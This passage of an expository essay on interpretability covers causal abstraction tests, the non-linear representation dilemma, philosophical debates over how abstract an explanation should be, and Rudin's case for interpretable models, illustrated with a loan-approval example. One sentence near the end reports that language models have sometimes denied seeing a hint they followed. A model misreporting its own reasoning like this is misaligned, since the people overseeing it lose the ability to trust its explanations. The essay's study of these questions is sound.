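The debt check can't be hidden elsewhere in A. After the first step, A carries forward only the inner neuron's signal and customer history, and both are 0 for both applicants, so nothing left in the network distinguishes them.

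However, one swap is not enough to confirm an algorithm. Network C, which contains the inner neurons of both A and B, approves when the debt check is copied in this example, just as B does. But suppose the base is an approved newcomer with a high income and low debt, and the failed debt check comes from the refused applicant. B would refuse, but C computes 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3, which is above 1.5, and still approves. This failed prediction reveals the extra route that an analysis of C's circuits could miss.

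Few real networks would pass every swap. Researchers therefore report the proportion that come out as predicted, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to quantify approximate abstraction:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps tested

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes work on large models as aiming for an approximate match. However, a wrong algorithm can also score high. Suppose the staff mistook A's inner neuron for a debt check and tried all 16 pairings of the four kinds of newcomer, including each kind with itself. The output would match the two-check algorithm in 12 of them, so the wrong algorithm would score 75%.

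### When the variables are spread over many neurons

The loan networks are convenient because each variable has its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a harder task, which is to classify two pairs of objects by whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that behaved like the results of those first two comparisons.

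They did find them after rotating the axes. A rotation re-describes a layer's activations as mixtures of neurons without losing information, just as a walker's position can be given as distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east. The researcher swaps one of the mixtures and then translates the result back into neuron values. A training procedure called distributed alignment search finds the rotation that makes the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

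That last step is somewhat worrying, because the researcher is now training something to make the hypothesis succeed. A rotation is fairly rigid, which limits how easily it can be made to fit a false hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation or any other simple map.

### With an unrestricted map, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm that solves the task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

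- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Network A breaks the assumption about different internal states, which is why no map could find a debt check in it. But it takes very little to repair this. Add two idle neurons, i and d, that record whether income is high and debt is low and have no outgoing connections. They can't affect any decision. Call A's original inner neuron H, and consider only newcomers. Instead of describing the internal state by H, i and d, describe it by i, d and

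r = H − i × d

This map loses no information, because H = r + i × d. When the network runs normally, r is always 0, because H is on exactly when i and d both are. If we call d the debt check and repeat the swap, the base supplies i = 1 and r = 0, and the source supplies d = 1. Translating back gives H = 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the network approves, as the two-check algorithm predicts. The same map gives the right result for all 16 pairings of newcomers.

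So a network that never checks debt separately gets a perfect score on the test for a separate debt check. The researcher's map combines the two checks by multiplying i × d.

The general proof uses the same freedom. A swap can create a combination of values that no real input produces. An unrestricted map can translate each such combination into an internal state that gives the algorithm's output, and the assumptions guarantee that such states exist.

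An existence proof might not matter if nobody could find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. One of their tasks closely resembles the loan example. The network must compute (a and b) or (b and c), where a, b and c are three comparisons. This is equivalent to b and (a or c). They trained one network to follow the first formula internally and another to follow the second, then tested both algorithms on each network. With linear maps, the test distinguished the two algorithms. In the layer trained to follow the formula, each network scored perfectly on its own algorithm, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With a flexible non-linear map, itself a small neural network, the differences in score almost vanished.

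They also tested language models on sentences like those in Mahale's study, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. For a model with 410 million parameters, the fit was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps.

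Some maps were hard to find. For the task with two pairs of objects, an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step never scored much above 50%. Sutter and colleagues blame this on the limited capacity of their map. Still, a method that finds an algorithm in random weights cannot by itself show that a trained network follows one.

### Which maps should count?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This would exclude the map containing i × d, and it distinguished the right and wrong algorithms in the experiment above. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks on which researchers have found variables with linear maps, and in 2025 they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. But small networks that repeat sequences do store information non-linearly, so a linear test could miss an algorithm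 that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear maps means assuming something about how networks store information, which is part of what the researcher wanted to discover.

Linear maps can give misleading results too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, as it added two-digit numbers. The ones digits carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model stores the carry as a variable, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

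The model apparently didn't need the variable in the map. Removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers acknowledge that models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this small drop is strong evidence but not proof. The map had combined two unrelated directions. Along one, the model's internal states differed according to whether the digits carried. Pushing the states along the other moved the answer up or down by ten. The researchers could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no rule for addition would do.

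They got a more obviously absurd result with a different model, Pythia 1B. A linear map made the model appear to choose between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender, as if it followed a rule that gives "The woman next to the counter are". The model represents gender and has a direction that controls the verb, but it doesn't follow that rule.

Geiger and colleagues offer a different reply to the 2025 theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when a contrived map matches the two, because the map lets someone control the network. But they say such a match lacks explanatory value. They argue that people rarely want to explain a fixed list of behaviours, and that a good explanation helps predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, she should also be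 able to compare arrows, provided she can tell up from down.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. When they tested a map on names that were not in its training data, the fit to the random language model fell sharply. The fit to the trained model was still perfect with the non-linear map and fairly good with a linear one.

Testing a map on new inputs is therefore a good defence against finding algorithms in random weights, but a weaker one against maps that exploit a trained network's real structure. The carry map worked on sums kept out of its training, and there are no unseen newcomers on which the map for the idle neurons could fail. Deleting the supposed variable is a better check in such cases. If the lender's staff delete i and d, every decision stays the same, so neither neuron can be part of how the network decides.

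### What "really follows" can mean

A claim that a network follows an algorithm is incomplete until it specifies which maps the researcher allowed, which inputs she tested and how many swaps came out as predicted. Once these are specified, the claim can be plainly true or false. If each variable has to be a neuron, B follows the two-check algorithm and A doesn't, which is as much a fact about the networks as their weights are. If any map is allowed, the claim adds almost nothing to saying that the network gives the right answers. Researchers have no agreed rule for limiting the maps, and Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case.

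The highest-scoring account may not be the best one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would match the network exactly. But a simpler algorithm without the exception may explain more, because it lets us describe the network's answer for that pair as a mistake. It may also predict new cases better.

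The choice of map matters to an engineer who wants to stop a long customer history from making up for high debt. If she believes the two-check account of network A with its idle neurons, she will look for a connection from customer history to the debt check so that she can cut it. No such connection exists, even though the debt check has a perfect score under that map.

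## How abstract should an explanation be?

An account can be true of a network and still be too detailed or too vague. Suppose the lender counts debts above £10,000 as high, and the refused applicant owes £18,000. The staff could say that the applicant owes £18,000, owes more than £10,000, or did not meet the lender's criteria. All three statements are true, and each is more abstract than the one before. Philosophers call the choice of terms for an explanation the variables problem. Some argue that each outcome has a best degree of abstraction, and others that the best degree depends on who is asking.

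### A pigeon that pecks at red

The usual example is a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was scarlet" is too specific, since it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card. "Because the card was red" is better. "Because something stimulated it" is too general if "stimulated" covers everything that makes this pigeon peck: red things, food, a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to its brain.

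Most people agree with this ranking, but it is hard to find a rule that produces it. According to interventionism, an influential theory of causal explanation, an explanation is better the more what-if questions it answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Newton's law of gravitation explains an object's fall more deeply than Galileo's law does, because it also covers what would happen if the Earth had a different mass. But *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) points out that by this standard, a more detailed explanation always seems better. Listing the state of every neuron in the pigeon would answer more what-if questions than saying "the card was red".

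Some philosophers think that extra detail never makes an explanation worse. On this view, the particular carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any one carcinogen accounts for only a small share of cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. People who want to prevent the disease therefore target smoking.

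Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, defends proportionality, roughly the requirement that an explanation cite a cause neither more specific nor more general than what the outcome depends on. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Woodward as saying that, other things being equal, we should prefer explanations that "more fully represent or exhibit those patterns of dependence that hold". Suppose a pigeon pecks at red cards of any shade. Explaining its pecking by "scarlet" fails because it wrongly predicts that the pigeon won't peck at crimson cards. But "stimulating" seems to pass, since the pigeon pecks if and only if something stimulates it. A rule that only penalises wrong predictions can't exclude that explanation.

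Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replied that interventionism can account for our preference for moderately abstract explanations. The reply uses two definitions:

- **More abstract:** X is more abstract than Y if the actual value of Y implies the actual value of X, but not the other way round. A scarlet card must be red, but a red card need not be scarlet.
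- **More specific:** X is more specific than Y if Y combines X with other variables, and changing those others, while X has its actual value, affects neither X nor the outcome that Y predicts.

"Red" is more specific than "stimulating", which also covers food. With a red card in front of the pigeon, adding or removing food doesn't change the card's colour, and the pigeon pecks either way, so food is irrelevant to this peck. The resulting rule is to choose the more specific explanation, or the more abstract one if neither is more specific.

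The rule works for the loan. For a newcomer, "did not meet the criteria" means having a low income or high debt. If the applicant's debt stays high, changing their income doesn't affect the refusal, so the more specific explanation, "high debt", is better. "You owe £18,000" is too specific, like "scarlet", because it suggests that someone who owed £17,000 might have been approved.

Vague statements, such as Mahale's coarse statements about circuits and the verbaliser's general themes, are harder to contradict, but that doesn't make them good explanations. For example, "You did not meet our criteria" is hard to contradict because it is true of every refusal, so it doesn't tell applicants why they in particular were refused.

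### What makes an explanation of an AI system deeper?

Buijsman (2022) applied these ideas to AI in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*. On this account, an explanation needs a rule that gives the right output, within some margin of error, for the actual input and for at least one other input with a different output. A counterfactual alone therefore doesn't qualify. "The window would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" may be true, because the ball that broke it would have dropped short, but it explains little without the law of gravity. "Low debt would have got you the loan" is useful to the applicant only because it suggests a rule, and the applicant may guess the wrong one.

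Buijsman then gives three marks of a deeper explanation: more abstract variables, greater breadth and greater accuracy. Blanchard's limit on abstraction applies to the first. In one of Buijsman's examples, an image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone could explain the mistake by listing the yellow pixels, by mentioning the yellow shovel, or by saying that the picture is mostly yellow. The last explanation is the most abstract, and it is the best of the three if the classifier also labels pictures as bananas when other objects supply the yellow. Buijsman thinks that is likely but did not test it.

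Accuracy can favour the less abstract explanation. Suppose only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease. "High cholesterol" and "high low-density cholesterol" may both fit a particular patient, but the first gives wrong predictions for people whose cholesterol is high-density. For AI systems, Buijsman suggests measuring accuracy by the average squared difference between the explanatory rule's output and the model's.

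Breadth is more controversial, because Buijsman counts an explanation as deeper if it also applies to other models. For example, a network learned to recognise a tench, a kind of fish, by detecting human fingers, because anglers were holding the fish in most of the training photographs. The network made this mistake because an irrelevant feature went together with the right answer in its training data. The same explanation could apply to a hiring system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs.

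Many interventionists deny that an explanation is deeper because it applies more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases. The combined law covers more systems than Boyle's law alone, but it gives no further information about what the pressure of a gas depends on. This objection is convincing, but it doesn't undermine the tench example. The explanation in terms of training data would be just as good if no other network had ever made such a mistake, because it answers another what-if question about this same network, namely what would have happened with different photographs.

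### A colour called "redow"

Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and yellow cards but not at orange ones. Lemeire and Buijsman invent the word "redow" for anything that is red or yellow. When the pigeon pecks at a red card, "because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was redow".

Blanchard's definitions give the opposite result, that "redow" is better than "red". "Redow" is more abstract, because every red card is redow but some redow cards are yellow. "Red" would still be better if it were more specific in Blanchard's sense, but it isn't. To test this, we would have to change whether the card is yellow while it stays red, which is impossible if a card has only one colour. The same feature of the definition correctly makes "red" better than "scarlet", since a card can't be scarlet and crimson at once.

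Explanations should be allowed to use some combined categories. If a pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow cards, "because the card was brightly coloured" is a good explanation, even though it covers several colours. Lemeire and Buijsman point out that brightness is a single quantity, while no comparable quantity groups red and yellow without orange.

They turn this into a definition using Kolmogorov complexity. Let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that recognises members of a set S. The set is decomposable if it can be divided into parts S₁ and S₂ such that

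K(S) = K(S₁) + K(S₂ given S₁)

"Given S₁" means that the program for S₂ can reuse the program for S₁. If the equation holds, describing the parts separately adds no length, so the combined category was only a list. A variable is uniform if its set is not decomposable.

A rough count illustrates this. If colours are arranged by hue, red is one continuous range, and orange lies between it and yellow. Describing red takes two numbers, one for each end of its range. Describing "redow" takes four, two for red and two for yellow, so splitting it into red and yellow adds no numbers. Splitting red into scarlet, the end of the range nearest orange, and the other reds takes three numbers instead of two, because the dividing line adds one. Red is therefore uniform in a way that "redow" isn't.

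Uniformity alone doesn't determine how abstract an explanation should be, since scarlet, red and colour can all be uniform. Lemeire and Buijsman look for the largest set that contains the actual case, includes only cases with the same outcome, and is not decomposable. For the original pigeon, that set is all red things. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, the set would be all scarlet things. So the best explanation depends on which colours the pigeon pecks at, and someone has to test that by showing it other cards.

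Strictly speaking, the definition can't decide cases as small as "red", for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity can't rank formulas for the loan model. A language with a built-in word for "redow" could reverse the result. Lemeire and Buijsman recommend the measure for comparing explanations rather than for finding the perfect one. Counting the numbers or conditions in an explanation is a reasonable substitute if one fixes the vocabulary first.

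The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a different way to exclude mixed categories. A rock and a sonic boom can each break a window, but in his view an explanation may combine them into one cause only if the underlying physical processes are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from biology. Biologists seem happy to use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies, despite the physical differences. Lemeire and Buijsman's rule avoids this problem because it requires a short common description, not physical similarity.

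### Coffee, cups and debts

Lemeire and Buijsman illustrate their approach with a hypothetical network that recognises coffee in pictures, and they assume it labels all their examples correctly. The first picture shows dark brown coffee with foam. If the network also recognises lighter coffee, "brown" is a better explanation than "dark brown with foam". A detailed description of a cup is too specific if the network also accepts a simple drawing of one, and a flower pattern in the foam is irrelevant if plain foam works too. "Rounded shapes" fits the pictures but is probably too general. Confirming that would require showing the network other round things, such as a ball, and checking whether it still labels them as coffee.

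The loan model is small enough that one can apply the definition in full by counting conditions. The model refuses newcomers who have a low income or high debt, a group that takes three conditions to describe. This group splits into newcomers with a low income, which takes two conditions, and newcomers with high debt, which takes one more because "newcomer" can be reused. The total is still three, so the group of refused applicants is decomposable, and the explanation "did not meet the criteria" is too general.

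The largest suitable group that includes our refused applicant is "newcomers with high debt". Two conditions define this group, and dividing it further, for instance by income, would add a third. The best explanation by this definition is therefore "your debt is above the limit and you are not a long-standing customer". It leaves out the exact sum owed and the applicant's income, which played no part in this refusal.

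The definition works less well for a newcomer with a low income and high debt. This applicant belongs to two suitable groups of the same size, newcomers with a low income and newcomers with high debt, so the definition allows either explanation. But someone who heard only about the debt might pay it off, apply again, and be refused because of their income. This can happen because Lemeire and Buijsman define an explanation as a condition sufficient for the outcome. They don't require it to show what would have changed the outcome, though that was central to Buijsman's earlier account.

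The result also depends on the vocabulary an explanation may use. Lemeire and Buijsman note that "something stimulating" could become a good explanation for scientists who had looked inside the pigeon's brain and found that red, food and tickling all set off the same process. In the lender's case, network A has an inner neuron for "high income with low debt". If explanations may refer to that neuron, A refuses anyone for whom the neuron is off and who has no history with the lender. That rule has two conditions and can no longer be split without loss, so the best explanation is that the applicant showed neither ability to repay nor a record with the lender. Network B has no such neuron, but it has a debt check that long-standing customers always pass, so its best explanation for the same applicant is "failed the debt check".

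Networks A and B make identical decisions, so this difference appears only if the explanation is allowed to use their internal parts. The definition includes no rule for this, so someone has to decide.

### Two circuits, one algorithm

The level of description can also change the answer to a factual question, such as whether two networks work the same way. Researchers have studied this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 5 + 7 = 0 on a 12-hour clock that starts at 0. Small networks learn this task well, and earlier studies found two different circuits for it. Both place each number at a point on a circle, but the "clock" circuit adds the angles of the two points, while the "pizza" circuit averages their positions. One network can contain both circuits.

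*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a family of possible answers spaced a fixed step apart, and the correct answer is the one with the most combined support from all the groups. McCracken and colleagues compare the two circuits to programs that run the same search with different data structures.

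Any two networks look alike if the description is vague enough. "They both add the numbers" is true of every network that does the task, and it is about as informative as "something stimulated the pigeon". The shared algorithm is more specific because it makes predictions that could have failed. It describes each neuron in the first layer as following a simple wave. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with such waves, the networks stayed accurate over a wide range of training settings. Later layers of the transformers, the kind of network used in language models, needed more complicated waves. The theory also predicts that networks need only a few wave frequencies, and that this number should grow with the logarithm of the size of the clock. The researchers found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and a simpler type.

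The two circuits combine the numbers differently but share a more general method. Someone can use the shared method to predict how a network will handle a larger clock, but needs to know which circuit the network contains to edit its weights. McCracken and colleagues don't know why certain changes to a network's design make it use far fewer frequencies, and they acknowledge that everyone may have missed something important about what these networks learn.

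### When a simpler network needs a longer explanation

Abstraction doesn't always make explanations shorter. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) explain an image classifier's answer with a set of pixels that is provably sufficient, meaning that the answer can't change if those pixels keep their values and the others vary within a specified range. Proving this for a large network takes a long time, so they merge neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces a range for each output that always contains the original network's value, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

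The reverse doesn't hold, as they show with a network that has three inputs and two possible answers. Fixing the third input alone guarantees the original network's answer. In the merged network, fixing only that input lets the scores for the two answers range from 4 to 28 and from 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Fixing the second input as well narrows them to 12 to 28 and 31 to 59, which no longer overlap. The merged network therefore makes the second input look necessary when it isn't.

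The table gives the average number of pixels in the explanation when the researchers set a time limit.

| Neurons kept | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 507 | 851 |
| 30% | 340 | 687 |
| 50% | 286 | 346 |
| 70% | 326 | 312 |
| 90% | 373 | 311 |
| All | 409 | 449 |
| Starting small and adding neurons as needed | 204 | 308 |

The explanations get shorter at first as the network becomes more detailed. For the digits, they get longer again above 50%, because proofs take longer for bigger networks and the program runs out of time before it can remove all the unnecessary pixels. Bassan and colleagues got the shortest explanations by starting with a small network and restoring detail only where a proof failed.

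All these explanations are lists of pixels, so only the network is made more abstract, not the terms of the explanation. Still, the result shows that explanations taken from a simplified model may include features the real model doesn't need. Short explanations can also be wrong. Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that check sets of pixels on samples instead of proving that they are sufficient, gave sufficient explanations in at most 25% of cases.

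### Short explanations cover more cases

Even a short list of pixels is hard to interpret. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains a model's behavior on groups of images with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". The method finds the pattern of activations that corresponds to each concept, erases some concepts from the network's representation of an image, and checks whether the network's answer changes. One kind of explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when all the others are erased, such as "harbour" alone for some images of ships. The other kind is a smallest set whose removal changes the answer.

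The method often finds hundreds or thousands of explanations for a group of images, but most apply to only a few images. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than those with three or more. In most groups, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for long explanations is unnecessary.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. A set of three concepts counts as an explanation of an image only if no smaller part of the set also explains it, so longer sets that include "harbour" can't count for any image that "harbour" explains alone. Two images also share an explanation only if each concept in it is present in both or absent from both, and a longer list gives the images more chances to differ.

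Keeping only the explanations with the widest coverage can mislead us about the loan model. "Long-standing customer" explains four of the five kinds of approval. "High income and low debt" is longer and explains only two, but one of those is the approval of a newcomer, which the first explanation doesn't cover. An auditor who saw only the first explanation would conclude that newcomers never get loans.

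Some of the widely applicable explanations were also strange. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top five concepts. The classifier may be relying on something irrelevant that these words happen to match, or the method may have mislabelled a pattern, which can happen even when a concept is at a convenient level of abstraction. Canizales and colleagues suspect that their translation between models contributed to such results for one type of network.

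### Does it depend on who is asking?

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that the right level of abstraction depends on the context. Researchers debugging a model need detail, and so do doctors who want to learn new signs of a disease from a medical AI. Someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction will generally prefer a more abstract explanation that is easier to grasp. Schuster and Boge draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, so no explanation is ideal for everyone. They also defend pluralism, the view that a phenomenon can have several acceptable explanations.

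They describe the choice as a trade-off between the size of an explanation and its errors. For the loan model, we could choose the rule with the lowest value of

number of conditions + λ × share of the eight kinds of applicant it gets wrong

where λ sets how much errors matter. "Approve everyone" has no conditions and is wrong about three kinds of applicant. "Approve long-standing customers" has one condition and is wrong about one kind, and the full rule has three conditions and no errors. "Approve everyone" is best if λ is below 4, the one-condition rule if it is between 4 and 16, and the full rule if it is higher. Nothing about the model determines λ. It depends on how much the reader can take in and what a mistake would cost.

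The two views mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The person asking decides which outcome needs explaining and what to compare it with. Buijsman notes that this comparison probably determines which variables are relevant. If the question is why the model refused the loan instead of approving it, the applicant's exact debt is too specific. But suppose the model gives each applicant a risk score that rises with every pound owed. If the question is why this applicant scored slightly worse than someone who owes £17,000, the applicant's exact debt of £18,000 is the right level of detail.

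For a given question, the model's behaviour rules out some answers no matter who is asking. "Scarlet" suggests something false about crimson cards whether the listener is a scientist or a child. A manager deciding whether to rely on the refusal needs less detail about the mechanism than an engineer does, but a vaguer reason for the refusal wouldn't help, because the manager is asking a different question, such as how often the model is wrong about newcomers with high debt.

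Proportionality and the reader's needs conflict when the best-fitting explanation is too long for the reader to follow. Proportionality favours that explanation, but the reader needs a shorter one, which is sometimes wrong. An applicant who asks why a lender refused them can follow an explanation with two conditions, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have no short rule that fits even one refusal exactly. Someone then has to decide which errors are acceptable.

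## Is an approximate explanation good enough, or should the model itself be interpretable?

If a model has no explanation that is both short and accurate, its owner can accept an explanation with some errors or switch to a model people can read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for switching to readable models wherever the stakes are high, as in bail, medicine and credit. Several philosophers have since defended approximate explanations, and some researchers would rather test models than explain them.

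### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a perfectly accurate explanation could replace the model, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who sees it for only one case cannot tell whether that case is among the 10%.

Suppose the lender's staff find that a points card reproduces their network's decisions. The card gives one point for high income, one for low debt and two for being a long-standing customer, and approves anyone with at least two points. They could use the card to explain the network, but it would be simpler to replace the network with the card, so that the explanation is the decision procedure itself.

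Even an imperfect copy may be a good replacement. If the network predicts repayment correctly for 80% of applicants and a card disagrees with it on 10% of applicants, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The card is therefore right for between 70% and 90% of applicants, and the lender has to compare its predictions with actual repayments to find out how accurate the card is.

Rudin goes too far in moving from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, because a lender can check a network's predictions against repayments without any explanation. But her worry about the explanation is hard to answer. The surrogate rule about long-standing customers was right about the refused applicant but misleading about debt, and staff who saw only the network's weights would have to run similar applicants through the network to notice this.

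An explanation can also match a model's outputs while citing the wrong features. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so the linear model could rely on race even if COMPAS does not.

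### Rudin's evidence

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, found one that is about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Long forms also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of 130-entry forms with at least one error is

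1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

This is good evidence that courts don't need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complicated to follow.

In 2018 FICO, a credit-scoring company, ran a contest that is closer to the lender's problem. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the contest's data. One of them, an additive model that Rudin helped build, won a prize. It gives each feature its own score and adds up the scores.

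Interpretable models can also help researchers improve their data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

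Rudin's general reason for optimism is that limited data rarely singles out one best model. If many models fit almost equally well, at least one of them may be simple. Rudin calls this collection of good models the Rashomon set and suspects it is often large. This is a conjecture, since even a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

A program can find a simple model in the set by weighing each model's errors against its size, for instance by adding a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Such searches can be very hard, though CORELS finished the Florida search in under a minute. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computing, expertise and staff time than black boxes.

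### What later comparisons found

Later comparisons on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, support part of Rudin's claim. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

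The simplest readable models do much worse than the best methods. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system from chess. The best linear model scored 919, and the leading method, an ensemble of neural networks, scored 1569. That gap implies the leader should win about 98% of comparisons between the two. Elo depends on how often a method wins, not by how much, but the differences in error were also large. On average, the best method for each dataset had 31% less error than the linear model and 6% less than the leading ensemble.

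Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabFM* (2026) presents a large pretrained network for tabular data that won most of its head-to-head comparisons with every baseline, including carefully tuned ensembles of decision trees. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference in performance between black boxes and simpler models is therefore less secure than it was in 2018, though still plausible for many datasets.

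A lender can't easily tell in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen types on 216 datasets. Some types were consistently better at predicting numbers, but there was no stable ranking for yes/no classification, and the measured properties of a dataset did little to predict which type would do best. The models designed to be especially compact took much longer to train.

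Some researchers make only the last step of a network readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system in which each prediction is a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, and anyone can inspect the weights. On 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.2% of an opaque counterpart's. A lender could use it to show a refused applicant which past borrowers counted most. But a neural network still determines which borrowers are similar to the applicant, and the weights don't show why. The same limitation applies to Rudin's own example from image recognition, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures.

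Nobody has a readable model that is about as capable as a large language model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, say only that research on the internal workings of networks may someday help people build one. Until then, a lender that receives letters and bank statements could use a language model to extract income, debt and customer history from them, and the points card to make the decision. Staff could check each extracted fact against the documents, which is much easier than checking why a language model refused someone.

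### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that Rudin would reject. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know which considerations swayed most of its members, such as protecting recreational areas. They accept this kind of explanation even though nobody can follow the workings of the members' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine doing a person's job should be held to the same standard unless there is a reason to demand more.

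On this view, two features are often enough for someone to assess whether a decision was justified:

- The explanation presents the decision as the result of beliefs and aims, as in Dennett's intentional stance, or in some equally brief form.
- It tracks the system's behaviour, so that people can use it to predict outputs, including outputs for new inputs, significantly better than chance.

An explanation should both predict the network's decisions and be understandable, because neither is enough alone. Someone could predict a network perfectly by running a copy of it and still not understand its decisions. A short account that attributes beliefs to the network might be easy to understand but have nothing to do with what the network does.

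Zerilli's example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone told that "it believes that snow indicates a wolf" can see that the decision was unjustified, without knowing anything about its neurons. Similarly, the lender might say that its model aims to avoid defaults and believes that newcomers with high debt often default. The refused applicant could then dispute that belief.

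The second condition needs a more precise standard. The explanation "the model approves people with low debt and refuses the rest" is right about five of the lender's eight kinds of applicant. That is better than a coin toss would do on average, but no better than always guessing "approve". Zerilli suggests that explanations of machines should predict at least as well as the explanations people give for their own decisions, but admits that nobody may be able to measure how well people's explanations predict.

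Zerilli wants a deeper explanation when the short one doesn't predict reliably, or when engineers need to repair or improve a system. Very simple systems may also need a fuller explanation, since what they do barely resembles deciding.

To judge a model's recommendation, a person needs to know both what pattern the model relies on and why that pattern exists. One model learned that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. Doctors had probably treated these patients more aggressively, so it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma protects people. For some patterns nobody knows the cause, and then even a detailed account of the model may not settle whether its decision was justified.

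Rudin and Zerilli disagree most clearly about a risk score that is correlated with race but doesn't use it. Rudin considers an explanation that cites race false. Zerilli agrees that it is somewhat misleading, but thinks it is still valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reveals a real correlation. An auditor can use that explanation to check whether black defendants get higher scores, but a defendant can't use it to find out which facts counted against him.

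Zerilli also assumes that a network has no motive to deceive, so its stated reasons are at least as trustworthy as a person's. The assumption is reasonable for a network that only produces a risk score, but weaker for language models, which write their own explanations and have sometimes denied seeing a hint they followed.

### How accurate are people's own reasons?

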